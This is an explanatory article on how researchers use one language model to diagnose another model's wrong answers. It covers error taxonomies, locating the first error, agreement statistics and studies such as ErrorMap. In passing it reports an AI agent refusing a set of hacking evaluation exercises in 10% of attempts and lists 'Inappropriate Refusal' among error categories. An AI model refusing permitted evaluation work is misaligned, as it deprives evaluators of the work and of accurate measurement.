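# Using a stronger AI model to diagnose why a weaker model's answer is wrong

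## What does it mean to diagnose a wrong answer?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that answers questions by producing text. Diagnosing a wrong answer means working out where the model went wrong. For example, it may have misread the question, converted a unit incorrectly, or made a multiplication error. People can do this by reading the model's work, but researchers often use a second language model, usually a more capable one. They then count how often it gives each diagnosis across many wrong answers and report the totals as explanations of why models fail.

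The subject model is the model whose wrong answer needs explaining, and the diagnosing model examines the subject model's work to identify what went wrong. The diagnosing model relies mostly on the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the subject model generates before or with its answer. It usually gives its diagnosis as a cause label, such as "unit conversion error", from a category list, which contains the possible labels and their definitions. Many papers call this list a taxonomy.

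### Why evaluators want causes, and why they ask models for them

Researchers normally test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each with a reference answer that counts as correct. A model's score is the share it gets right. Two models with similar scores can fail for quite different reasons. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used a diagnosing model to compare two older Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Pro scored 4.8% higher on average, and the diagnosis found far fewer computation errors and cases of incomplete reasoning in its answers. A developer can use this kind of diagnosis to check whether a new version fixed the errors it was meant to fix. A customer might decide that Pro is worth paying for if their work involves calculation, but not if they mostly want text written.

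The causes of wrong answers also affect what a benchmark measures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied three benchmarks reputed to require hard reasoning or specialist knowledge, and found that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. They were miscounts, miscalculations and missing parts of the answer. If those labels are right, a low score on such a test is only partly evidence of weak reasoning.

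Sometimes a model fails because it refuses the task, not because it lacks the ability. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) on a set of hacking exercises. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. A pass rate doesn't distinguish those refusals from attempts where the agent tried and failed.

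Reading traces takes people a very long time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed over 500 hours of expert labour to mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level maths problems, or about 16 minutes a step, including rounds of review. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the fatal mistake in 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. This took the experts 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes a run, and each was unsure of about 15% to 30% of their own verdicts. The AI Security Institute's hacking tests produced 6,390 transcripts. At 27 minutes each, one person would need about 2,900 hours to read them, and probably longer, because many are as long as a novel.

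Evaluators therefore use models to help read transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by several evaluation bodies, calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset. It advises people to read a sample closely, use models to scan for patterns, and check what the models report. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also presents model-assisted reading as a way for evaluators to check more than they otherwise could. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing, is a typical recent case. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, diagnose a selection of failed traces one at a time. They then sorted the diagnoses into five kinds of failure and charted how often each occurred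 for each model.

### Four tasks under one name

"Diagnosis" covers at least four tasks: judging that an answer is wrong, locating the first error, naming its type, and showing that the error caused the wrong answer. They get harder in roughly that order, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

Judging whether an answer is wrong usually means comparing it with the reference answer, but reference answers contain mistakes too. An audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), found over 20 errors in the built-in calculators of *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), a test of medical calculation. One calculator multiplied in a unit conversion where it should have divided. When the reference has a fault like that, a subject model can calculate correctly and still fail the question, and a diagnosing model will then look for an error that isn't there.

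Locating the error means finding the first error, the earliest step in the trace that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. If a model gets a weight wrong and then multiplies the wrong weight correctly, the multiplication is not a new error. A reference solution helps because it gives the correct steps as well as the correct answer. Checking only the final answer is not enough, because models sometimes reach a right answer through wrong steps. It is easier to tell that a solution contains a mistake than to find where the mistake begins. Pandit and colleagues scored GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, on a 100-point scale that combines performance on sound and flawed solutions. It scored 89.5 for judging whole solutions and 69.7 for finding the first wrong step.

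Naming the type of error means choosing a cause label from the category list. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this with the easier tasks. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions to maths word problems so that each contained one error, of one of nine known types. They then tested eleven models, including GPT-4, on the flawed solutions. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4 noticed that something was wrong 93.0% of the time, found the step 84.3% of the time, named the type correctly 51.6% of the time and produced the corrected answer 88.3% of the time. So in more than a third of cases, GPT-4 could fix a mistake that it had put in the wrong category. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the gap means that a wrong label need not come from a failure to understand the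 mistake. The model may distinguish "calculation error" from similar categories differently from the people who wrote the list.

Showing that the error caused the wrong answer is a different kind of task, because a trace can contain a harmless mistake, such as a wrong number that the model never uses again. Zhang and colleagues therefore call an error "decisive" if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, with everything before the mistaken step kept as it was and everything after it following from the correction. When a run contains several decisive errors, they count the earliest as the principal cause. A repair test applies this definition to an actual trace by correcting one suspected step, letting the subject model continue, and checking whether the answer becomes right. *EDIT* (2026), a method for training models to grade exam answers, similarly treats a step as error-causing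 if repairing it recovers the correct mark.

Many researchers skip this last task but write as if they had done it. Li and colleagues call the first wrong step "the root cause" of the error. This does little harm in their data, because each solution has only one error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ask their diagnosing model for the first major error "that caused the prediction to fail", reasoning that an early mistake tends to spoil what comes after. That is often true, but the natural failures they diagnose can contain several independent mistakes, and the diagnosing model only reads the text, without running a test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is more careful to distinguish the earliest point at which a run went off course from the step whose correction would have avoided the failure, since the two may differ.

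### One wrong dose, two reasonable labels

Suppose a patient weighs 154 lb and needs 5 mg of a drug per kg of body weight each day, split into two equal doses. How many mg is each dose? There are 2.2 lb in a kilogram, so the patient weighs 70 kg and needs 350 mg a day. Each dose is 175 mg.

The subject model writes that 154 lb is 77 kg. It multiplies 77 by 5 and gives the result, 385 mg, as one dose.

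Both mistakes are realistic. Unbound Medicine's *Pediatric Dosage Calculations* warns prescribers to convert pounds to kilograms properly and to specify whether an amount is per day or per dose. *Individualized dosing in the precision medicine era*, a review of dosing practice, also lists the pounds-to-kilograms conversion as one source of calculation errors.

The model answered 385, but the correct answer is 175. The first error is easy to find, because 77 kg is the earliest false statement in the trace. But two careful readers can both read the trace correctly, quote lines that support them, and still label the failure differently. One calls it a unit conversion error, because that is where the trace first goes wrong. The other says the model missed a condition, because the question asked for one of two doses and the model gave the whole day's amount. The second reader can add that the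 missed condition doubled the dose, while the conversion error raised it by only 10%.

A study that allows only one label per answer needs a tie-break rule for traces that fit several. Published rules differ, and they would label the dosage trace differently. *MedCalc-Bench* counts only the earliest error, which would select the conversion. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro labels the "most critical mistake" leading to the wrong answer. That would probably select the missed condition, which fits the study's category for misunderstood problems, such as computing an area when the question asked for a perimeter. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in video, ranks its categories in advance, so one group takes priority when a trace fits both. Under such a rule, the dosage trace's label would depend on which category the researchers ranked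 higher.

The category list can make even a single mistake ambiguous. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists error types for clinical calculations. The 77 kg exactly fits its definition of a unit conversion error, which includes using an incorrect factor. The missing division by two could go in either of two categories, because the list counts a formula with an omitted term or operator as a formula error but also mentions omitted terms under arithmetic errors.

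Like the dosage trace, many wrong answers show evidence for more than one category. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined 1,546 wrong answers that twelve models gave to maths problems in eleven languages. A diagnosing model recorded the evidence for each category separately and found evidence for more than one in 50.1% of the answers.

Correcting just one of the mistakes would still leave a wrong dose, so it's unclear whether either should be called the cause. Someone who saw only the final answer, 385, might well guess that the model had forgotten to convert pounds to kilograms but had split the dose correctly, because 154 × 5 ÷ 2 is also 385. The trace suggests a different explanation. How far to believe it depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. A diagnosing model that reads only the text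 can't tell whether the trace is faithful.

### Measuring agreement between readers

Since careful readers can disagree about a label, researchers need to know how often they do. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same label. It has a serious flaw: raters will agree on some cases by luck, and on a great many if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

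kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is how often the two raters would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below that level.

Say two raters read 100 wrong answers and decide for each whether the cause was arithmetic.

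| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A: no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 70 = 80 answers, so raw agreement is 80%. Each rater says "yes" 20% of the time. By chance, both would say "yes" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the answers and "no" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

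That figure is much lower than 80% because, as the table shows, most of the agreement comes from answers that neither rater blamed on arithmetic. Of the 30 answers that at least one rater blamed on arithmetic, the raters agreed on only 10. If rater B were replaced by someone who said "no" every time without reading anything, raw agreement with rater A would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.

This problem gets worse as the category gets rarer. Artstein gives an example in which annotators read a text of over 19,000 words and mark the roughly 200 that record the renaming of a gene. Two annotators could mark entirely different sets of 200 words and still agree on about 98% of the text, but their kappa would be slightly below zero. Lists of model errors often have many categories, most of them rare, so a high rate of raw agreement on any one of them may mean very little.

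The effect also appears in current work with model raters. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) had two models judge whether summaries of an AI agent's earlier work still contained the rules of its task. The models agreed on 88.8% of the rules, but that figure was inflated because the large majority of rules had survived. Kappa was 0.681.

Critics of kappa have a point. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 medical trials, in one case by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84.2%, but kappa, in a version for more than two raters, was 0.042. Zec and colleagues call this a paradox and recommend another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.881. But the three evaluators had put only 4, 0 and 6 trials in the "community" class. With so few cases, and one evaluator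 who never used the label, the ratings offered hardly any evidence that the three could recognise a community trial. A kappa near zero is a harsh summary of these ratings, but 0.881 seems generous. No single value of kappa separates good agreement from bad. It makes sense to report kappa together with raw agreement and how often each rater used each label.

Agreement also has to be measured separately for judging correctness and for diagnosing causes, because a high kappa on the first doesn't support the second. Beesetty found that native speakers and a diagnosing model agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct, but barely better than chance on which wrong answers showed a particular cause.

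Two raters can agree on every label, giving a kappa of 1, and still be wrong. For example, both might miss the first error, the bad conversion in the dosage trace, and write "missed condition". To measure accuracy, researchers need cases where they already know what went wrong, such as cases where they planted the error themselves.

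## How is the diagnosing model set up, and where do the categories come from?

Most researchers who use a diagnosing model start by collecting the subject model's wrong answers. They then give the diagnosing model each question with the subject model's trace and usually the reference answer, and ask for a label and an explanation. Finally, they count the labels. Their choices at every step affect the final percentages.

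### From wrong answers to percentages

The researchers first decide which answers count as wrong. This is simple when a question has one correct number, but harder when answers are scored on a scale. For benchmarks that use a scale, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues set a cut-off, apparently at 70% of the maximum score. They prefer a high cut-off because few bad answers score above it, and they rely on the diagnosing model to identify answers below it that have no real error.

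Automatic marking also marks some correct answers wrong because they are oddly written. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, built MWPES-300K, a collection of 304,865 wrong solutions by 15 models. Some solutions had been marked wrong only because the model wrote "3 * 6" instead of 18. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove such cases before diagnosis. In spot checks, people found that under 1% of the remaining solutions didn't belong in the collection.

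*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) studies whether compressing a model, by storing its numbers less precisely, changes how it reasons. It covers right answers as well as wrong ones, since a collection of only wrong answers would miss cases where the model reached a right answer through bad steps. The diagnosing model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, handles right and wrong answers in separate passes, because judging whether a right answer came from proper reasoning is a different task from explaining a wrong one.

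The diagnosing model needs at least the question and the trace. Most researchers add the reference answer, and some add a full reference solution. Sun and colleagues found that models explain errors well if they are told that the solution is wrong and given the correct answer. But because reference answers can be wrong, the model needs a way to report that it found no error. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues let the model leave the diagnosis blank.

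The researchers then specify what the diagnosing model should output. A fixed format such as JSON, structured text that programs can read, lets them collect thousands of diagnoses automatically. If they also ask the model to quote the trace, people can check each diagnosis against the text.

They must also decide whether an answer can have more than one label. If each answer gets only one, the percentages add up to 100% of the wrong answers, but the second mistake in a case like the dosage example is not recorded. Sun and colleagues allow several labels, so their percentages are shares of errors, not of wrong answers. Their figures for just four of the 15 models imply about 320,000 errors, more than the number of wrong solutions in the whole collection.

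Some traces fit no category, so Oladri and colleagues let their diagnosing model answer "Unclassifiable". Without that option, the model would have to assign those traces to a category that doesn't fit. The researchers leave unclassifiable cases out of the percentages, which is reasonable as long as readers know how many there were.

The biggest choice is where the categories come from. Researchers can write a list in advance, build one from the diagnosing model's descriptions of errors, or train a model on labels that people assigned. For a task with known steps, such as a medical calculation, the categories can come from the steps.

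### A list written in advance

An early study, *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested models on 869 college-level problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Two students read wrong solutions by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and marked where and why each solution went wrong. The researchers used 112 of these notes, with help from GPT-4, to draw up a list of ten skills that a model might lack, such as calculation, spatial perception and causal reasoning. GPT-3.5 then received each problem with the correct solution, the wrong solution and the ten definitions, and had to choose one skill by number, with no option for unclear cases. GPT-3.5 was therefore diagnosing its own mistakes rather than those of a weaker model.

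Two human annotators checked 151 of the labels and judged 123 (81%) correct. They could see GPT-3.5's label when they judged it, which is a more lenient test than labelling the answers independently. The researchers also write that they discarded about 20% of the labels as wrong, but it's unclear whether anyone checked the labels outside this sample.

One of the published examples has a wrong label that nobody seems to have caught. The problem asks for the wavelength of an electron moving at 1% of the speed of light, and the answer is 243 picometres. A model prompted to reason step by step answered 8.09. It made a calculation error when it multiplied the numbers, which gave a momentum 30 times too large. GPT-3.5 labelled the error as causal reasoning instead, because the solution used the relativistic formula for momentum, which is unnecessary at that speed. But using that formula changes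 the momentum by only 0.005%.

The mix-up matters because Wang and colleagues draw conclusions about these two categories. They report that step-by-step prompting cut calculation errors from 29.0% to 13.6% of failures, while causal-reasoning errors rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. They use the electron problem as an illustration. One bad label doesn't overturn the finding, but if GPT-3.5 often made this mistake, part of the shift came from mislabelling.

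Oladri and colleagues also use a fixed list, applying six categories to 30,000 model outputs. Two people independently labelled 300 outputs and reached a very high kappa of 0.906, but this measures agreement between people, not the accuracy of Llama's labels. Two separate model passes over another 600 outputs agreed on only 71.3%.

Agreement was much worse for some categories. "Confidence Snowballing" means that one early error carries through otherwise correct reasoning, as in the dosage trace, which has the wrong weight but multiplies it correctly. The two people agreed perfectly on this category, but the two model passes agreed on none of 36 cases. Oladri and colleagues flag the category as less certain, but one of their headline results is that it fell from 15.8% of one model's wrong answers to almost none after compression. I would want human labels before believing that result.

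### Categories grown from the errors

A list written in advance may not match how a model describes errors. Sun and colleagues tested this with the nine error types that Li and colleagues had used for their planted mistakes. GPT-4o sorted solutions with a single error into those types and chose correctly only 35.65% of the time. Its labels also changed when the researchers repeated the question.

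Sun and colleagues therefore let GPT-4o describe each error in its own words. A second model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm, k-means, then grouped descriptions with similar embeddings into 39 error types, such as "misunderstanding of problem requirements". They report that accuracy rose to 83.33% with these categories, and from 27.45% to 74.57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model.

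Part of this gain is probably due to how the groups were made. They come from GPT-4o's own descriptions, so they suit the distinctions it already makes. That makes its labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o reads the traces any better.

The number of types, 39, also depends on the grouping method. The researchers used three statistical criteria, which pointed to a range of 35 to 45, then to 38, and finally to 39. Other grouping algorithms divided the same data into 26, 28 or 38 types.

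Sun and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses were useful. They added descriptions of relevant past errors to new maths problems as warnings, and the models' scores rose. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper gives two different baselines for the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same benchmark, implying gains of either 26 or 4.5 points. Higher scores also wouldn't prove that the diagnoses were right. The warnings made GPT-4o check its own work far more often, which could help even if a warning named the wrong cause.

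### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues developed a method called ErrorMap and used it to build ErrorAtlas, a general list of error categories. Their diagnosing model is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. For each wrong answer, it receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The correct answers are most useful when the reference answer is just a letter or a number, because they usually include the steps. The researchers acknowledge that these correct answers help the model compare right and wrong outputs "rather than diagnose root causes".

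The diagnosing model first lists the steps, facts or formulas that a correct answer requires. It then checks the wrong answer for each one, recording whether it is present, how well the subject model handled it, a quotation as evidence, and any comment. Finally, it identifies the first major error and describes it in a short summary and a free-text label.

The prompt requires the diagnosing model to describe a weakness in the subject model's thinking, such as failing to recognise a fact, and not just report that the subject model chose the wrong answer. This makes the labels more informative, but it also encourages the diagnosing model to guess what the subject model failed to understand, which the trace may not show.

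In one published example, the subject model had to find all positive whole numbers a, b and c whose cubes add up to 2001. The only solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The subject model found all three but gave only one as its final answer. The diagnosing model listed six criteria and labelled the failure "Incomplete solution set", which seems right. It also detected that the subject model had stopped searching too early, though this did no harm because no solutions remained. However, two of the six evidence fields contain the diagnosing model's description of the trace instead of a quotation. Researchers who want real quotations can have a program check that each one appears in the trace.

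Next, gpt-oss-120b groups the free-text labels. It reads up to 500 at a time, proposes at most 25 categories, revises them as it reads more labels, and reviews the final list. It then assigns each label to one category. The process can repeat inside each category to create smaller ones. For example, one error went into Computation Error, then Formula Misapplication Error, then Spatial Geometry Error. The model sees only the short labels at this stage, not the traces, so it can't correct a bad diagnosis.

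To build ErrorAtlas, the researchers took about 10% of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, or roughly 7,000 wrong answers. The whole process took about three hours. It produced 17 categories:

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Missing Required Element | 15.56% |
| Specification Misinterpretation | 11.5% |
| Logical Reasoning Error | 9.09% |
| Incorrect Identification | 8.98% |
| Computation Error | 8.45% |
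| Output Formatting Error | 7.7% |
| Irrelevant/Extraneous Content | 7.06% |
| Factual Error | 5.72% |
| Incomplete Reasoning | 5.03% |
| Counting/Enumeration Error | 4.65% |
| Answer Selection Error | 4.39% |
| Naming/Symbol Error | 3.16% |
| Tool/API Usage Error | 2.83% |
| Unit Conversion Error | 1.82% |
| Inappropriate Refusal | 1.39% |
| False Positive Detection | 1.02% |
| Error Detection Failure | 0.7% |

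The remaining 1% or so went into "Other" and "Hard to Analyze". These shares depend heavily on the choice of datasets. Fourteen of the 35 test whether models can call software functions correctly, and eight are medical. On the three benchmarks known for hard reasoning or specialist knowledge, Logical Reasoning Error made up 35% of errors instead of 9%.

The results also depend on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. In the Spatial Geometry example, the subject model wrongly treated nine planes as having no special alignment, so it used a formula that didn't apply. That is arguably a reasoning mistake, but it counts as a Computation Error. On those three benchmarks, 44% of errors supposedly had little to do with reasoning, but half of those are computation errors, so the 44% may be too high. Some of the smaller categories are odd. Inappropriate Refusal, for instance, has a subcategory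 for the opposite problem, failing to refuse a forbidden request.

### How demanding were ErrorMap's tests?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that ErrorAtlas covers 95.2% of the errors, which means that almost all of them went into one of its 17 categories rather than "Other", "Hard to Analyze" or a rare category that the researchers had dropped. Coverage doesn't measure whether the errors went into the right categories, since a list with only one category, "mistake", would cover 100% of them.

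The accuracy test gave a second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, an error and two labels, the one ErrorMap had assigned and another picked at random from the list. Qwen chose the assigned label 92% of the time, but a random alternative is usually easy to reject. For the dosage trace, the assigned label might be Unit Conversion Error and the alternative Inappropriate Refusal. Choosing between Unit Conversion Error and Specification Misinterpretation would be harder, but a random draw seldom produces such a close pair.

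ErrorMap could score that well even if every label were wrong. Suppose it always assigned the second-best of the 17 categories. A perfect judge would still choose that label unless the random alternative was the best one, which has a 1 in 16 chance. The score would be 15/16, or about 94%. A harder test would always use the most plausible other category as the alternative, or have people choose from the full list without seeing ErrorMap's label.

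The researchers also had Qwen check the diagnoses themselves, and it accepted 91.1% of them. They point out that checking a diagnosis is easier than writing one, which is often true, but they don't report how often Qwen accepts plausible but wrong diagnoses. When they reworded ErrorMap's prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the labels named different errors in 25 pairs. They suggest this may be because people can describe the same error in several ways.

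They also rebuilt the category list to see whether they would get the same one. With a reworded prompt and a larger sample, they matched 88% of the original categories. With a smaller model and a smaller sample, they matched only 52%. Some of the matches are generous, such as Unit Conversion Error with "Incorrect Data Handling" and Naming/Symbol Error with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error".

The only comparison with human diagnosis uses MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Its creators had sorted GPT-4o's errors by hand: 39% were reasoning errors, 35% came from missing knowledge, 12% were calculation errors, 4% were misunderstood questions and 10% were something else. ErrorMap produced five categories of its own, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a similar distribution, but they compared only the totals. Two reviewers could each attribute 39 of 100 wrong answers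 to reasoning without agreeing on any of those answers. The comparison is therefore some evidence that ErrorMap gets the overall distribution of errors roughly right, but very little evidence that any individual label is correct.

### Training a model on human labels

Another approach is to have people label many answers and train a model to imitate them. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* with AttriData, a set of 21,702 mostly Chinese answers from two chatbots, 8,026 of which contain an error. Three annotators labelled each answer, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement on the error category was high, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.832. However, this figure seems to include the many answers without errors, so it partly measures whether they agreed that an answer was fine.

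The list has six main categories and 15 narrower ones. Several describe what is wrong with an answer but not why it went wrong. For example, "Truncation" means the answer stops too early, and "Incorrect Answers" means it doesn't match the reference answer. An annotator could reasonably label the dosage example "Incorrect Answers", "Process Error" or "Result Error", but a developer couldn't learn about the pounds or the second dose from any of these labels.

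Xu and colleagues used most of AttriData to train MisAttributionLLM, a small model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It writes an explanation, then chooses one category, then gives a score. They tested it on 2,896 answers that they had kept out of training:

| Model | Finding errors (F1) | Naming the category (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| MisAttributionLLM | 0.970 | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 | 0.885 | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 0.613 | 44.1% |

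F1 combines the share of flagged answers that contain errors with the share of errors that the model finds. A score of 1 is perfect.

A small model can therefore beat a much larger one at this task, or at least beat the late-2023 version of GPT-4. But the test answers came from the same chatbots and annotators as the training answers. MisAttributionLLM was trained on thousands of examples of how these annotators used their categories, while GPT-4 was given only the instructions. Some of the advantage therefore comes from training on the annotators' conventions. That is useful to a company that wants consistent labels for its own chatbot, but the advantage may not carry over to other models or another category list.

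The category labels mattered for training. When Xu and colleagues trained the model without them, it flagged almost every answer, and only 34.8% of the flagged answers contained errors. About a third of the test answers had errors, so flagging every answer would have done almost as well. The finished model gives only one category per answer, and the researchers leave errors that occur together to future work.

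### Failures, categories, failure modes and fixes

However researchers get their categories, a category is not the same as a cause. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on reliability, distinguishes observed failures, the categories researchers sort them into, the underlying failure modes, and the fixes. Researchers can't observe the failure modes directly, so the paper treats the categories as a "noisy proxy" for them and notes that nobody has independently measured how good the proxy is.

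In the dosage example, the observed failure is an answer of 385 mg instead of 175 mg, and "unit conversion error" is a category. The failure mode is whatever led the subject model to write 77 kg. The model may have divided 154 by 2 instead of 2.2, or it may have skipped the conversion, halved 154 because the question mentions two doses, and written "kg" after the result. The trace and the label would be the same either way, but the fix might differ. A conversion tool would help a model that uses the wrong factor, but a model that skips the conversion might also skip the tool.

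A single fix can also cover several categories. If a model can run Python code, it can avoid many errors in arithmetic, counting, unit conversion and dates. For a developer deciding whether to add this ability, it doesn't matter much if the diagnosing model confuses arithmetic errors with unit conversion errors. Confusing either of them with a misread question would matter more, because running code wouldn't help with that.

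Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that failures tend to fall into a small number of recurring modes, partly because published lists contain roughly 8 to 20 categories. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because researchers choose how finely to divide the errors, so the 17 categories in ErrorAtlas don't show that models have 17 ways to fail. ErrorMap's settings allow at most 25 categories at each level. Arbuzov and colleagues also cite MWPES-300K, which has 39.

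## Can a model find the step where the reasoning first goes wrong?

A cause label describes a particular mistake, so the diagnosing model has to find the right mistake before labeling it. If it misses the first error and picks a later step, it will label whatever looks wrong there instead.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Early models were bad at finding the first mistake, even in simple puzzles. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,186 traces in which Google's PaLM 2 worked through tasks such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of shuffled objects. In one trace, the model had four words to sort and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, at least three people with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each trace, and they agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4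 did best of the five models tested, but it identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of the traces.

The models were much better at fixing a mistake once they knew where it was. When given the true location and asked to redo the reasoning from there, they corrected many wrong answers and changed few right answers to wrong ones.

GPT-4 scored 52.9% when it judged one step at a time, 43.4% when it reasoned at length about each step before judging it, and 39.8% when it read the whole trace and named the faulty step. But each separate check is another chance of a false alarm, and Tyen and colleagues found that the models did worse on sound traces as the number of checks grew. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one step in a sound trace of 50 steps.

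Newer experiments also suggest that knowing the location helps, though none of them is as clean. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models tried to find the first error in their own wrong solutions and started again from the step before it. The new attempt succeeded two to four times as often when the restart point actually came before the first error. Some of that difference may come from the problems themselves, since a model is probably more likely to find its mistake in a problem it nearly solved.

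In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps a model to be told where its reasoning went wrong, but not why. Nemotron-3-Super, an Nvidia model, attempted 30 competition maths problems 64 times each, and a panel of four other models flagged faults in 877 of the 1,920 reasoning traces. Nemotron then tried those problems again with its old trace in view. Its accuracy on them rose from 57.6% to 71.2% when it saw only which steps were flagged, and to 76.2% when it also saw what the panel thought was wrong and how serious it was.

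The researchers didn't include a second attempt without feedback, so it's unclear how much of the first rise came from the locations. The further five-point rise is better evidence that the panel's descriptions were useful. But some descriptions included the corrected value, which would help even if the panel had misdiagnosed the error.

### What a reference solution adds

The models Tyen and colleagues tested had to find the mistake without a reference solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) measured how much a full reference solution helps. It used two sets of wrong solutions with the first error already marked: 1,002 attempts at grade-school word problems, averaging about six steps, and 2,077 solutions to harder maths problems, averaging about 13.

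Six models were tested on finding the first error under three conditions. In the first, each model received only the problem and the wrong attempt. In the second, it also received the reference solution. In the third, it received a corrected version of the attempt in place of the reference solution. The same model had written this correction earlier using the reference solution, keeping the attempt's original method and changing only what was needed to make it right.

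The table shows the percentage of first errors that five of the models located exactly:

| Model | Grade-school: attempt only | With reference solution | With corrected attempt | Harder: attempt only | With reference solution | With corrected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
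| Llama3-70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| Random guess | 18.3 | – | – | 9.5 | – | – |

Most models did better when given the reference solution, but even with it, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the first errors on grade-school problems.

One reason is that a reference solution often takes a different route. In one published example, the attempt has six steps and introduces an unknown, x, while the reference solution has three steps and no unknown. No intermediate values match until the attempt's fourth step, so a model can't compare the two line by line. It can compare the attempt with its corrected version that way, and the first line that differs should be the first error. Methods like ErrorMap face the same problem, since the correct answers they use from other models may also take a different route.

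Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which Alibaba trained for maths, did worse on the grade-school set when it had the reference solution, falling from 45.0% to 30.4%. With its own corrected attempts, it fell to 19.1%, barely better than guessing. Srivatsa and colleagues found that in these attempts it often left the original mistake in place and added false steps later to reach the reference answer. In one case, it could solve the problem correctly on its own, including the step it had failed to correct. According to the paper's text, the reference solution lowered the model's score on both sets, but the paper's figures show a rise on the harder one, from 21.9% to 28.5%.

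A reference answer can therefore help a diagnosing model, but it can also mislead one that works backwards from the answer instead of checking the steps. People checked 90 of the corrected attempts. Most models' corrections were accurate in over 93% of cases, but Qwen's were accurate in only 69.6%. The corrections therefore need to be checked before the error locations are trusted.

Across the models and conditions, the ability to solve a problem was also only weakly related to the ability to find the error in someone else's attempt at it.

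### Newer models and longer traces

All six of those models date from 2024, and their low scores are out of date for short solutions. They were partly out of date even then. ProcessBench, a widely used test from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. The model has to name the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so the score stays low if either is low. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, a small "reasoning" model that OpenAI released in 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

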